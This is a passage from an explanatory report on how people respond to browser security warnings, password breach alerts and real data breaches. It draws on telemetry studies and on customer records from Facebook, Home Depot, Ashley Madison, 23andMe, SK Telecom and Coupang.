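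The more realistic experiments gave up some control. Zou and colleagues used real breaches and real passwords, but had to rely on participants' own reports of what they did. They offered a dollar for a screenshot of the password reset email, and only 77 of about 320 people who reported changing a password sent one. Schlackl and Pethig used invented news because surveys after a real breach reach people who have already heard about it, leaving no comparison group, but their participants had no reason to fear for their data.

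None of these experiments told people that AI had made attacks cheaper, and the results suggest conflicting predictions about what would happen if a service did. The bulletproof glass effect would lower trust in the service that told its users, while the phone customers' loyalty suggests that little would change. After the privacy scandal, attention was back near its old level within forty days. An experiment on such a statement would need to record what people store and where, because an honest statement succeeds only if people move files like passport scans and leave holiday photos where they are.

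Measuring whether the statement prevented harm would take far more people. Suppose 2% of users suffer a loss from a breach each year, and a good statement cuts that to 1.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to follow about 10,800 people in each group for a year, while Zou and colleagues had about 350 in each. Only a service with many users could run such a trial, and it would have to withhold the statement from half the participants.

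## Telemetry: what people do when real warnings appear

Browser makers can run very large studies of how their existing users respond to warnings by collecting anonymous telemetry reports. Each report might record that a certain kind of warning appeared and that the user turned back, and the maker adds up millions of reports. The users agreed to share usage statistics, typically when they first opened the browser, but nothing reminds them of this when a warning appears, whereas a laboratory participant knows that a researcher is waiting for her to finish a task.

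### How often people turn back

For *Alice in Warningland*, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt counted more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox in spring and early summer 2013. Malware warnings appear before sites that may install harmful software, phishing warnings before fake sites that try to steal passwords, and certificate warnings when the browser cannot verify a site's identity. The table shows the click-through rates.

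| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most users heeded the warning in five of the six cases. Security experts had expected much worse, mostly because of laboratory studies of older warnings, including small pop-up boxes that browsers had since replaced with full-page messages. The laboratory setting probably inflated click-through rates too, since 55% to 80% of participants clicked through slightly earlier versions of Firefox's certificate warning, compared with 33% of users in the field.

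Part of the 37-point gap between Chrome's 70.2% click-through rate and Firefox's lower rate comes from what each browser counted. Suppose a user meets two sites with faulty certificates, leaves one at once and visits the other nine times. Firefox saved the user's decision, so it would have shown two warnings and recorded a click-through rate of 50%. Chrome showed the warning on every visit, so it would have recorded nine click-throughs in ten warnings, or 90%. Chrome also gave users no way to open some important sites, such as PayPal, when their certificates failed, and it left those cases out of its count. Akhawe and Felt estimated that this exclusion could explain up to 15 points of the gap.

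The design of the warning also mattered. When Chrome's developers briefly showed users a version of Firefox's warning, adherence rose from about 30% to 44%.

Of the people who clicked through Chrome's certificate warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who turned back did so within 3.5 seconds. Users dismissed the most common certificate error fastest, and they clicked through it 82% of the time, compared with 57% for an expired certificate. Both patterns fit the habituation that experimenters have measured. However, some sites trigger the common error on every visit, so regular visitors may have good reason to ignore it.

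Technical skill did not reliably make people more careful. Firefox users on Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, clicked through 35% of phishing warnings, while those on Windows clicked through 9%. Linux gives no extra protection against a fake login page, so some Linux users may have trusted their own judgement, or their computers, too much.

A major limitation of telemetry is that it cannot show whether a person was wrong to click through a warning. To protect privacy, the browsers did not report which site the person was visiting, and they could not tell whether an attacker was present. A student who clicks through to her department's badly configured website has probably made the right choice, but she raises the click-through rate as much as someone who gives a bank password to a thief.

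### Obeying a warning without understanding it

For *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues then rewrote Chrome's certificate warning in short, plain sentences that a sixth-grader could read. They added a bright blue button that led back to safety, and showed the link to continue only after a click on "Advanced". They call this opinionated design, because the layout steers users toward one choice. For a month they showed four versions to randomly chosen users of test editions of Chrome, with more than 4,000 warnings for each version.

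| Version | Adherence |
|---|---|
| Old text, old design | 30.9% |
| New text, old design | 32.1% |
| New text, new design on grey | 58.3% |
| New text, new design on yellow | 53.3% |

The new text alone raised adherence by 1.2 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The new layout raised it by another 26 points. When Chrome adopted the grey version for everyone, adherence rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later. In the phone-app experiment described earlier, adherence fell sharply within three weeks, but those students saw about 70 warnings, while most Chrome users saw no more than one certificate warning a month.

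People's understanding improved much less. In one-question surveys, Felt and colleagues asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email. With the new text, 49% correctly answered that a hacker might read the email, compared with 38% with the old text. The only other choice was malware, so guessing would have produced 50%. When asked what a hacker could see if they ignored the warning on a bank's website, only 18% of those who read the new text picked bank statements. Another 65% thought the hacker could see everything on the list, including documents on their own computer.

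Felt and colleagues wanted users to understand warnings, and to obey them without understanding only as a fallback. How much a lack of understanding matters depends on whether the browser or the user has the relevant facts. For a malware warning, the browser has nearly all of them, because almost every site on its list is dangerous and few visitors have a good reason to continue. Someone who turns back because the button was blue loses nothing by not knowing what malware is. With a certificate warning, the user has facts that the browser lacks, such as that she is on airport wifi or that the site is a library catalogue she has used for years. A design that persuades people to turn back makes them more cautious overall without helping them use those facts. In the terms used earlier, it changes the level of trust but may not change discrimination.

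Anyone who controls a screen can use the same technique. A service can make "Back up all my photos" the blue button and hide "Choose which ones" behind a link. Users' choices would then reflect the service's interests.

The adherence figure also includes some people who got round the warning. A user who can't find the link to continue may open the site in another browser, and Chrome's telemetry would record her as having turned back. Felt and colleagues couldn't measure this directly, so they watched Chrome's help pages for complaints and found none from people who couldn't find the link. Mozilla faced the same problem when it rewrote Firefox's warnings, and its *Designing Better Security Warnings* lists keeping users from switching to another browser as a goal alongside their safety. The company therefore had a commercial reason to avoid stopping people too often, which may restrain a designer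 who would otherwise block everything.

Telemetry records what people did but not why. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Reeder, Malkin and colleagues, 2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users just after they saw a real warning. People gave many reasons for going on or turning back, and the reasons varied with the situation. The study found no single dominant failure, such as habituation, behind people's mistakes. This is consistent with the laboratory work, because people who rarely see a warning have little chance to get used to it. It also suggests that no further redesign will bring a gain as large as the one in 2014, since the remaining mistakes come from many small misunderstandings.

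Harbach's *Websites Need Your Permission Too* also combined telemetry with a survey, to study the prompts that ask whether a site may use a person's location, camera or notifications. The telemetry covered 28 days on more than 100 million Chrome installations, and 25,706 users answered the survey. People most often ignored or dismissed the prompts about location and notifications, and they found prompts more annoying when they did not grant the request. Most people gave a rational reason for their choice, so an ignored prompt hasn't necessarily failed.

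### What false alarms cost

Felt's slides for a talk, also called *Improving SSL warnings*, describe an ideal browser that warns only when someone is under attack. They also list ordinary causes of certificate errors, including a computer clock set to the wrong date, hotel wifi login pages, antivirus software that intercepts traffic, and school and employer filters. Website owners' mistakes cause errors too. *Alice in Warningland* cites earlier research that found 20% of the thousand most popular encrypted sites triggered a false warning.

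Suppose 100,000 certificate warnings appear and attackers caused 100 of them. If people heed true and false alarms equally often, Chrome's old warning, which people heeded 37% of the time, would protect 37 people and needlessly turn away 36,963. The new warning, heeded 62% of the time, would protect 62 and needlessly turn away 61,938. The redesign would therefore protect 25 more people and needlessly turn away 24,975 more, or 999 for each additional person protected. If each needless stop wastes a minute, protecting one more person takes nearly 17 hours of other people's time. That is worthwhile to prevent an intercepted bank login, but not to protect a library search.

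Now suppose the browser learns to recognise nine in ten of the false alarms and, for instance, tells the user to correct her clock instead of showing a warning. About 10,000 warnings remain, and protecting one more person takes about 100 minutes. Removing false alarms therefore improves every later decision, whatever the warning looks like, and makes a user who turns back more likely to be right. The share of true alarms in this example is invented because telemetry cannot measure it.

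False certificate warnings can also make people take malware warnings less seriously, although malware warnings are almost always right, because people confuse the two. Partly for this reason, Felt and colleagues reserved the red background for malware and phishing warnings.

Some warnings are also meant to put pressure on site owners. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announces that from 15 March 2027 the browser will show a full-page warning on any site whose certificate depends on an older type of key belonging to the company that issued it. Google has contacted the issuers and urged site owners to replace their certificates before the deadline. If the volunteer who runs a hobby forum misses the news, its members will see the warning even though there is no attacker. They may click through because they have used the forum safely for years, and some may then start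 clicking through warnings on their bank's site too.

### From the padlock to the permission prompt

For years browsers also showed a reassuring padlock beside the address of sites that used HTTPS, which encrypts data on its way between the browser and the site. The padlock did not indicate who ran the site or what happened to data once it arrived. A forum that stored passwords with an old, fast hash could have the same padlock as a bank.

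Few people read the padlock that way. Google's research found that only 11% of users knew it referred to encryption, according to the Engadget report *Google is replacing Chrome's lock icon*. Many thought it meant that the site was trustworthy, though phishing sites had padlocks too. Other people ignored it. In an eye-tracking study that Akhawe and Felt cite, none of the 16 participants looked at the padlock while browsing normally.

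The padlock also became less informative as it spread. Suppose that 40% of honest sites and 5% of fake ones had a padlock in its early days, and that 98% of honest sites and 90% of fake ones have one now. Seeing a padlock would once have multiplied the odds that a site was honest by eight, but would now multiply them by less than 1.1. A missing padlock would now multiply the odds that a site is fake by five, compared with about 1.6 before. Once nearly every site has a safety mark, a browser gives people more information by pointing out when the mark is missing than by showing it.

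Chrome made that change in stages. In 2023 it replaced the padlock with a neutral icon like those used for settings menus. Chrome's team chose the icon partly because it "does not imply 'trustworthy'", according to a statement Montti quoted in Search Engine Journal. By then Chrome had long marked sites without HTTPS as "Not Secure" in the address bar. People often overlooked that label, and it appeared only after the browser had connected, when an eavesdropper could already have read or altered the traffic. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, add that many unencrypted connections last only a moment before the site redirects the visitor to an encrypted page, so the label never appears.

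In October 2026, Google announced that Chrome now asks every user by default before it opens an unencrypted connection to a site. A dialog box warns that attackers could see or change what passes between the user and the site, and lets the user continue or go back. A billion users who had chosen stronger protection were due to get the warning in April.

Chrome could warn people before opening insecure sites only because such sites had become rare. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of page loads over HTTPS rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, then levelled off. Even if only 2% of page loads triggered a warning, users would see one every fifty pages on average, so the team limited repeats. Chrome asks on the first visit to an insecure site and asks again only if the user hasn't visited it for at least two weeks. It also skips addresses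 on a home or office network, such as a router's settings page, because only someone already on that network could interfere.

In a trial before the launch, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week. Early figures from the full launch are lower. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that nearly 95% of desktop users see none in a given week, and fewer than 1% see three or more. If the warnings were spread evenly, a typical user would see one about every 20 weeks. Keeping warnings this rare is a good defence against habituation, but the figures don't show how many people turned back or whether anyone escaped an attack.

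Part of the warning's effect may have come before users saw it, by prompting services to fix their sites. Before the launch, Thompson and colleagues contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted page loads. For many of them, switching to encryption was not especially hard, but nobody had got round to it. A company that fixes its site to avoid showing customers a warning protects all of them, including those who would have clicked through.

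### Alerts about stolen passwords

A browser can warn about a dangerous page just before it opens, but warning about a stolen password is harder because the theft may be years old. In February 2019, Google released a Chrome extension that checked each username and password, as the user logged in to a site, against more than four billion pairs from known breaches. To avoid revealing the user's login details to Google, the extension scrambled the username and password and sent only a short fragment of the result. The server returned all the records that shared the fragment, and the user's computer looked for a match.

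Nearly 670,000 people installed the extension in its first month. *Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting* (Thomas, Pullman and colleagues, 2019) reports that 316,531 of the users' 21 million logins, or 1.5%, used a stolen username and password pair. Credential stuffing means trying stolen pairs on many other sites. The true share was probably higher, because the extension counted a stolen pair only once per site but a safe pair at every login. People who install a security tool may also reuse fewer passwords than most.

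| Type of site | Logins with a stolen pair | Alerts that users chose to ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 6.3% | 27.1% |
| Adult | 3.6% | 38.5% |
| Shopping | 1.2% | 16.4% |
| Email and messaging | 0.5% | 14.0% |
| Finance | 0.3% | 18.6% |
| Government | 0.2% | 16.9% |

People were safest on the accounts where they had the most to lose. They may have saved their best passwords for their banks, which would sensibly match effort to risk, or banks may have enforced stricter rules and reset stolen passwords themselves. Thomas and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations. Entertainment sites are a weak point, since a password reused on a streaming account can open any other account that shares it.

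Users changed the password after 26% of the alerts and told the extension to ignore another 26%. They did neither for the remaining 48% during the study, though those alerted in its last days had little time to act. Of the new passwords, 94% were at least as strong as the old ones.

The 26% is close to the 23% to 31% who reported changing a password in the experiment by Zou and colleagues described earlier. Most of Zou's participants rarely used the account concerned, but Google's users had just logged in to theirs, so neglected accounts cannot fully explain why so few people act. The work involved is a more likely reason. People can heed a phishing warning just by closing a page, and 82% to 91% did. After a password alert, they have to find the right settings page on a site that may hide it, invent and store a new password, and do the same wherever else they used the old one.

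The alert appeared only when the user could do something about it, a principle Thomas and colleagues call "actionable, not informational". They decided against alerting people that a breach had exposed their email or home address, because neither exposure has a straightforward remedy. They also checked the exact pair of username and password, not just the username. Earlier research had found that 6.9% of stolen pairs still worked on Google accounts, so if Google had alerted people because their addresses appeared in a breach, about 93% would have had no Google password to change. People whose current passwords were exposed were ten times as likely as a random user to lose control of their account.

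Google estimated that the service cost $85,500 a year to run for 500,000 users, or about 17 cents per user. Google's figures are from 2019, and the share of logins at risk may have changed since, as thieves have gathered more passwords and more people use software to choose their own.

### Warning people before they store something

The browser warnings that worked best appeared before the harm and offered one easy, safe choice. A "Do not store this here" warning could work the same way if it appeared as the traveller uploaded her passport scan, when the safe choice takes a single click. A week later she would have to remember the file, find it and delete every copy, and responses to password alerts suggest that most people would not do this.

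People would soon ignore a warning that appeared on every upload. If 20 of every 1,000 uploaded files were identity documents, such a warning would be relevant 2% of the time. Software that recognised 90% of those documents and wrongly flagged 1% of the other files would show about 28 warnings, of which 18 (64%) would be relevant. On a service with end-to-end encryption, the app on the user's phone could check the file before encrypting it.

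The software would still lack facts that only she has, such as whether she needs the scan for a trip next week. If she does, "do not store" would be the wrong advice, and she would learn to click past it. A better prompt would offer to delete the file after 30 days, with that option as the blue button. With the $600 harm from the storage example and a 5% yearly risk, deleting the scan after a month would cut her expected loss from $30 to $2.50, and she would still have it for the trip. She could choose that option without knowing the baseline risk or how breaches happen.

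Automatic deletion should suit documents whose originals people keep at home. It would be dangerous for photos because it could destroy the only copy. Messages are difficult because the harm comes from years of them together, and no single message deserves a warning. A messaging app could ask once, at the start of a conversation, how long to keep it. A service that profits from keeping people's data has little reason to ask, so phone and browser makers may be better placed to do it, as they were with certificates.

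## Behaviour after breaches: natural experiments and customer records

Researchers can use sales records, deletion requests and subscriber counts to study what people do after a breach, without asking anyone to imagine one.

To measure how a breach changes behaviour, researchers must estimate what people would have done without it. A garden shop's customers, for example, spend less in October with or without a breach. A breach that exposes only some customers' data can serve as a natural experiment, with the other customers as the comparison group. Suppose customers whose data leaked spent $100 a month before the announcement and $75 after it, while the others went from $90 to $80. The victims' spending fell by $25 and the others' by $10, so the estimated effect of being a victim is a $15 fall in monthly spending.

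This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the breach. It also misses any effect the news had on both groups. If headlines frightened the unaffected customers into spending $10 less, the breach cost the shop $25 per victim, not the $15 the method estimates.

### Facebook users who learned whether they were victims

In March 2018, newspapers revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data through a personality quiz app. About 270,000 people had logged in to the app, which also collected their friends' profiles, 87 million records in all. Facebook then set up a page that told each user whether the app had taken their data. *Reactions by Actual Data Breach Victims over Time*, published in *Information Systems Research* in 2026, used that page to separate victims from people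 who had only read about it in the news.

The researchers surveyed American users on 7 and 8 April 2018, just before Facebook began notifying people, and again from 24 to 27 April. At the start of the second survey, participants visited the page and reported what they read there. Of the 380 people who completed both surveys, 104 were victims. The table shows changes in their average answers on seven-point scales, and the last column covers the 183 people who answered a third survey in November.

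| Attitude | Change, non-victims | Change, victims | Gap in April | Gap after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to keep using Facebook | +0.10 | −0.14 | −0.24 | +0.36 |
| Trust | +0.01 | −0.22 | −0.23 | +0.11 |
| Sense that Facebook broke its side of the bargain | −0.46 | +0.12 | +0.58 | +0.31 |
| Feeling violated | −0.42 | −0.01 | +0.41 | +0.10 |
| Sense of belonging on Facebook | +0.08 | −0.28 | −0.36 | 0.00 |
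| Anxiety about using it | +0.09 | +0.25 | +0.16 | −0.08 |

All the April gaps except the one for anxiety were statistically significant, but they were small. Two of the larger gaps arose mainly because people who learned they were safe calmed down, while victims stayed about as upset as before. Most people learned from the notice that they had less reason to worry, which they could not have learned from a general apology. Trust in Facebook was already low in the first survey, at 3.6 out of 7, though the intention to keep using it was higher, at 4.75.

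The victims were not a random sample, because users with more friends were more likely to have one who had taken the quiz. Each step up the survey's scale of friend numbers added about seven percentage points to a user's chance of being a victim. The results held when the researchers matched victims with similar non-victims. But the fall in intention to keep using Facebook disappeared when they left out the 27 victims who had logged in to the quiz themselves.

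By November, none of the gaps between victims and non-victims was statistically significant. In the third survey, the plausible range for victims' trust ran from 0.20 points below that of non-victims to 0.42 above, so any lasting loss was probably small. For the sense that Facebook had broken its side of the bargain, the range was −0.16 to 0.78, so the gap could have been as wide as it was in April. Because the first survey took place three weeks after the scandal broke, the study can show that victims came to resemble other users, but not that either group regained the trust it had in February. The study also did not record what anyone did on Facebook. Market researchers reported that the company lost 15 million American users, while Facebook said that its user numbers were still growing.

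### Why the anger fades

Two psychological theories could explain the recovery. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people who dislike a service but cannot easily leave feel uncomfortable, and ease the discomfort by deciding the service is not so bad. Under self-perception theory, customers notice that they are still using the service and conclude that the breach cannot have bothered them much.

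To compare the two, the researchers asked 653 people to imagine belonging to an invented network called SocialNet. Half read that most of their friends were only on SocialNet and that they had posted a lot there. The others read that their friends used various networks and that they had posted little. Everyone then read the same breach notice and answered the same questions. They answered the questions again 3 or 10 days later, after reading that a week or six months had passed.

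The locked-in group rated its intention to stay 1.21 points higher and its trust 0.45 points higher, but it also reported more inner conflict. This pattern fits dissonance, but the group's attitudes hardly improved between the surveys, while people who were free to leave became 0.22 points more willing to stay and felt 0.25 points less violated. The recovery over time came mainly from people with little to be uncomfortable about, which the researchers take as a sign of self-perception. The recovery happened within days, and imagining six months instead of a week made no further difference.

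Everyone in the experiment read about a breach, so the results cannot show how much of the locked-in group's extra trust existed beforehand. People may think better of a network that has all their friends on it. Trust did not recover in either group, but those who were free to leave became willing to stay again.

### What customers spent

Purchase records measure what customers do after a breach, which can differ from what they intend to do. *The effect of a data breach announcement on customer behavior* (Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika, 2018) studied a retailer that sold through several channels and had lost the data of customers in only one of them. It compared changes in spending after the announcement between customers whose data had leaked and those whose data had not. Victims cut their spending by 32%. *Reactions by Actual Data Breach Victims over Time* contrasts this figure with the small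 effects it found. The decline faded with time, and the retailer's best customers reacted least.

Some customers responded by moving to the retailer's other channels. They judged the parts of the company separately and avoided the one that had failed, which Lee and See would call functional specificity. The move made them safer only if the other channels stored their data apart from the breached one, which customers had no way to check.

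*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) found no sign that customers punished Home Depot, the American home improvement chain, after thieves took 56 million card numbers from its tills in 2014. The breach affected every store, so there were no unaffected customers to compare. The study instead compared sales at the 188 stores that had a branch of the main rival, Lowe's, within three miles with sales at the 114 that did not. If customers wanted to punish Home Depot, sales should have dropped more at the stores near a Lowe's, but the difference was about zero over the eleven weeks from the disclosure.

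The estimate is imprecise, though. Its margin of error runs from a 16% fall to a 19% rise in sales, and from a 5% fall to a 7% rise in the number of visits. If a tenth of shoppers had cut their spending by 32%, total sales would have dropped by about 3%, too little for this study to detect. The records also covered only debit card payments through one bank, and the comparison would miss a decline that affected all stores equally. The study is therefore good evidence that shoppers didn't leave in large numbers, but only weak evidence against a modest loss of customers.

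Customers reacted only briefly to some other breaches. Molitor's *Customer Responses and Economic Consequences of Data Breach Announcements* reports that a hotel company's revenue dipped for about two months and then recovered after a breach exposed more than 380 million records. Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information*, found that digital payments at a food delivery platform in India fell by 9% relative to cash straight after a breach, and that the gap closed within three months. Breaches at a bank and an online grocer had even weaker effects.

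By paying cash, the Indian customers were protecting their payment information, which the breach had not exposed. It had exposed their names, email addresses and passwords. Paying cash would limit what a future breach could reveal, but it did nothing about the leaked passwords.

### What people removed

Spending shows whether people still use a service, but not much about what they leave there. The hackers who broke into Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, announced that they had copied every user's details, including the kinds of affair each wanted. *When the Data Are Out* (Turjeman and Feinberg, 2024) tracked what men did with their photos on the site after the announcement. According to Michigan News' *Data breaches* (2019), the sample was 43,000 paying male users in the United States, 67% of whom were married or otherwise attached.

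The breach affected every user at once, so Turjeman and Feinberg used earlier joiners as their comparison group. They compared men who had been members for ten weeks when the news broke with earlier joiners at their own ten-week point, because people behave differently in their second week on a dating site than in their tenth. The table shows the announcement's effect, in percentage points, on the share of men who did each thing in a given week.

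| Activity | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted photos | +2.8 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Searched for other users | −0.3 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Sent messages | −1.4 | −2.4 | −1.9 |

In the first week, 28 more men per 1,000 than usual deleted photos. The surge was over by the second week, presumably because those who wanted their photos gone had already removed them. Turjeman and Feinberg saw hints of a return to normal by the third week, which is true of messages but not of searching, which was as far below normal as in the second week. The estimates don't extend past the third week. The other statistical methods they tried gave the same direction for nearly every effect but not always the same size. Their estimates for searching in the third week ranged from 3.4 to 7.4 points below normal.

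Few men did anything, considering what was at stake. Deleting a photo could not take it back from the hackers, but it could hide the photo from a neighbour who looked at the site after hearing the news. Married men reacted more strongly, which fits that motive. Men who kept their photos private reacted less. The privacy setting hid photos only from other members, and Turjeman and Feinberg suggest that these men may not have realised that the hackers had their data too.

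Customers of other services have kept using them while sharing less personal data. Some gave false biographical details or removed their card data, name and date of birth from the site, according to The Conversation's *Fear trumps anger when it comes to data breaches*. Fearful customers tended to stop using the site, whereas angry ones complained. If the traveller removes her passport scan from a service she otherwise likes, she is also withdrawing partially, and this would not show up in sales or login records.

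### What victims repaired

People cannot switch to another tax office, so a breach there shows how they respond when they cannot leave. *Reactions by Actual Data Breach Victims over Time* reports that Mikhed and Vogan (2018) found greater use of credit and fraud protection services after a breach at South Carolina's Department of Revenue. These services include credit freezes, which stop lenders from opening an account in someone's name until that person lifts the freeze. The increase shows that some victims responded, but not how many remained unprotected. A freeze also suits the risk only when thieves have enough information to impersonate someone, such as a tax number, and does not help when a conversation is leaked.

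For passwords, the best evidence is still the alerts and notices described earlier, after which roughly a quarter of people changed the exposed password. A larger share of customers acted after a breach at SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, that emerged in April 2025. Attackers stole data about SIM cards, the chips that identify a phone to the network, and the company offered everyone a free replacement. By late June customers had replaced 9.37 million cards, about four in ten, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Telecom Sees First Subscriber Increase Since Hacking Incident* (2025). The whole country was following the story and the company supplied the new cards, while people who need to change a password must usually find out how on their own.

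### Three mass departures

The largest counts of people leaving after breaches come from companies and regulators. These counts have no comparison group, and other events overlapped with the breaches, which made their effects hard to separate.

The order of events at the genetic testing company 23andMe helps to separate the effect of its breach on customers from that of its bankruptcy. teiss' *Lawmakers probe 23andMe bankruptcy over concerns about genetic data security* reports that a 2023 breach exposed data on nearly 7 million users. The flood of deletion requests came after the company filed for bankruptcy on 23 March 2025, which raised the prospect that a stranger would buy the database. The interim chief executive then told the U.S. Congress that 1.9 million users had asked the company to delete their data. Slashdot's *23andMe Says 15% of Customers Asked To Delete Their Genetic Data*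 puts this at about 15% of customers, though it would be nearer 13% of the 15 million or more mentioned at a congressional hearing.

The deletion requests from 23andMe customers were a response to news about who would hold their genetic data, so they are poor evidence of how people respond to breaches. They may also undercount the customers who wanted to leave. IAPP's *US officials question 23andMe's ability to navigate data protection during bankruptcy* reports that customers allegedly had trouble getting into their accounts and deleting their data.

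The sale of 23andMe alarmed customers more than the 2023 theft did. Deleting data before a sale keeps it from the buyer altogether, so customers who waited until 2025 acted when deletion could achieve most, whether or not they reasoned that way. But until then, the data the thieves had missed stayed on the same servers, where it could still have been stolen.

SK Telecom lost customers in two waves. South Koreans normally switch mobile operator about 500,000 times a month. In 2025 they switched about 700,000 times in April, 920,000 in May and 666,618 in June, according to The Korea Times' *Over 660,000 mobile carrier subscriptions switched* (2025) and an earlier report in the same newspaper. That is nearly 790,000 more switches than usual over the three months. Daily departures from SK Telecom reached the mid-to-high 30,000s at the end of April and then fell.

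Daum's *SKT responds to gov't order with termination fee waiver service* reports that a government investigation concluded in early July that SK Telecom was responsible for the breach and had broken its contract with customers. The company then let customers leave without the usual penalty, and about 166,000 went to its two main rivals in ten days. On the last day, 42,027 left, more than on the worst days after the breach (Asia Business Daily's *Over 160,000 Leave SK Telecom During Penalty Waiver Period*). This second wave of departures coincided with free exit, an official finding of fault, a deadline and fierce competition among the three operators for new customers, so nobody can say how many of the 166,000 left because of each.

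By then 835,214 customers had left for the two rivals since April. Anger doesn't account for all of the net loss of 601,376, because SK Telecom had stopped signing up new customers until 24 June and could not replace ordinary departures. Daum's *SKT's operating profit plummets 37% on year in Q2 after data breach* gives the company's own count, a net loss of 720,000. Either figure is about 3% of SK Telecom's subscribers.

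Coupang, South Korea's biggest online shop, disclosed a breach in November 2025 that affected more than 37 million customers, according to The Korea Times' *Coupang swings to Q3 loss on warehouse fire-related costs* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, its active customers fell by 700,000, or about 3%, to 23.9 million (Coupang, *First Quarter 2026 Results*, 2026). Some of that fall may have been the usual lull after the end-of-year shopping season. By the third quarter, Coupang had 25.2 million active customers, half a million more than a year earlier, and its paid programme had a record number of members (구, *쿠팡, 연간 적자 2조원 넘나…과징금·화재 겹쳐 수익성 회복 부담*, 2026).

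Coupang paid for part of that recovery with compensation coupons and extra marketing, so the rebound reflects this spending as well as customers' reactions to the breach. The company had fewer than 25 million active customers, so at least 12 million of the people affected were inactive when they heard the news. They were already not buying from Coupang, and the only useful step left to them was to delete their old accounts, which the customer figures would not record.

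### What staying means

About 97% of SK Telecom's customers stayed, and so did most of Coupang's. They may have trusted the companies again, but customers can also stay for convenience while expecting their data to leak again. Coupang told investors in May 2026 that the vast majority of paying members "never left", and that most of those who did had come back and resumed their old spending. It presented this as evidence that its shopping experience was pulling ahead of competitors', which is a claim about convenience rather than trust.

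Users may instead have stayed because leaving was too expensive or difficult, or because they had no better alternative. Walton College's *Understanding Short-Term Shock and Long-Term Recovery After Data Breaches*, which discusses the Facebook findings, warns that continued use may reflect high switching costs rather than renewed confidence. SK Telecom's fee waiver comes closest to a test. If the customers who stayed until July had regained their trust, few should have left once they could do so for free. But departures jumped, so the fee had evidently kept some customers from leaving.

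But over 22 million people stayed after the penalty was gone. They had other reasons to stay, including benefits that had nothing to do with security. CX Today's *South Korean Telcos Battle It Out For Customers After Data Leaks* lists half-price bills for August and 50 extra gigabytes of data a month for five months.

Home Depot's customers could have driven a few more minutes to Lowe's after the breach, but apparently few did, so the difficulty of switching cannot explain why they stayed. American law largely protects cardholders from fraudulent charges, so they had little to lose by going back. Hydari and colleagues also argue that hearing of one breach raises customers' estimates of the chance of another too little to change where they shop. This indifference may have been reasonable, and it differs from both renewed trust and being unable to leave. We can therefore infer almost nothing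 about customers' trust from their staying until we know how easily they could have left and who would have borne the loss.

### Whether leaving was the calibrated response

A breach is evidence that a service is weak, but leaving helps customers only if their new service is safer. Of the 793,187 people who had left SK Telecom for its two main rivals by 12 July, 418,817 chose KT, according to Asia Business Daily's *'SKT Penalty Waiver' Sparks Weekend Overheating*. In September, KT admitted that hackers had probably stolen subscriber information through illegal miniature base stations, which led to fraudulent payments. It later admitted that intruders had compromised its internal servers several times. More than 270,000 customers then left KT, and most of the benefit went to SK Telecom (TelecomTV's *SK Telecom claws back mobile subs as KT suffers*).

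Someone who moved to KT in May could not have known this, so the decision may have been sensible even though it turned out badly. But customers moved in both directions, which suggests they were responding more to the latest headline than to any lasting difference in security. Home Depot's customers would have had a similar problem, because changing shops did not guarantee a safer till. The thieves used a variant of the malware that had hit Target, another big chain, the year before.

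Leaving a breached service can also add to a customer's risk. In the earlier example, a breached service has a 12.9% chance of a breach next year and a typical one has 7.2%. If a leak of records that the first breach did not expose would cause her $600 in harm, her expected loss from staying is about $77. If she moves and the old service really deletes her records, it falls to $43. If she moves and the old service keeps them, two companies hold the data, the chance that at least one leaks it is 19%, and her expected loss rises to $115. Requesting deletion therefore matters more than switching, though record-keeping rules may limit what she can have deleted at a phone company or a bank.

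Leaving a breached company can still help other people, because losing customers gives the company a reason to spend more on security. In the two Korean cases, though, most of the financial damage seems to have come from sources other than lost customers. SK Telecom attributed its 37% fall in quarterly profit to one-off costs such as replacing SIM cards and compensating its dealers. In the second quarter of 2026, Coupang took a fine of about 625 billion won over its breach, equal to three-quarters of its operating loss for the quarter. A customer considering a costly switch need not feel that the company will go unpunished if she stays.

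For most of these customers, the calibrated response was narrower than leaving: replacing the SIM card, changing the password wherever they had reused it, and deleting stored data that they no longer needed and a thief would want. The men who deleted their photos from the dating site did some of this, which couldn't undo that breach but reduced what the next one could expose. Companies have little reason to count these steps. If every Coupang customer deleted her old addresses and saved cards but kept shopping as before, the company's number of active customers and sales per customer would stay the same.

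## Surveys and interviews: what people believe and say they do

Sales and login records show that most customers stay after a breach, but not how safe they think the service is. Researchers can ask about this directly in surveys and interviews, but the answers depend on people's memories and their willingness to admit what they didn't do.

### The cues people go by

Few people have much confidence in any kind of service, but they trust some kinds more than others. *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* (Ablon, Heaton and colleagues, 2016) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which only 9% of American adults were very confident that credit card companies could keep their records secure, and 6% were very confident that government agencies could. People trusted email providers, phone companies, search engines and social media sites least.

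It is hard to say whether that order is right. Financial firms had 739 data compromises in 2025, more than any other industry, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *2025 Annual Data Breach Report* (2026). But there are many financial firms, and the count is not adjusted for their number. People may also trust a card company because it refunds fraudulent payments, which has little to do with how likely a breach is.

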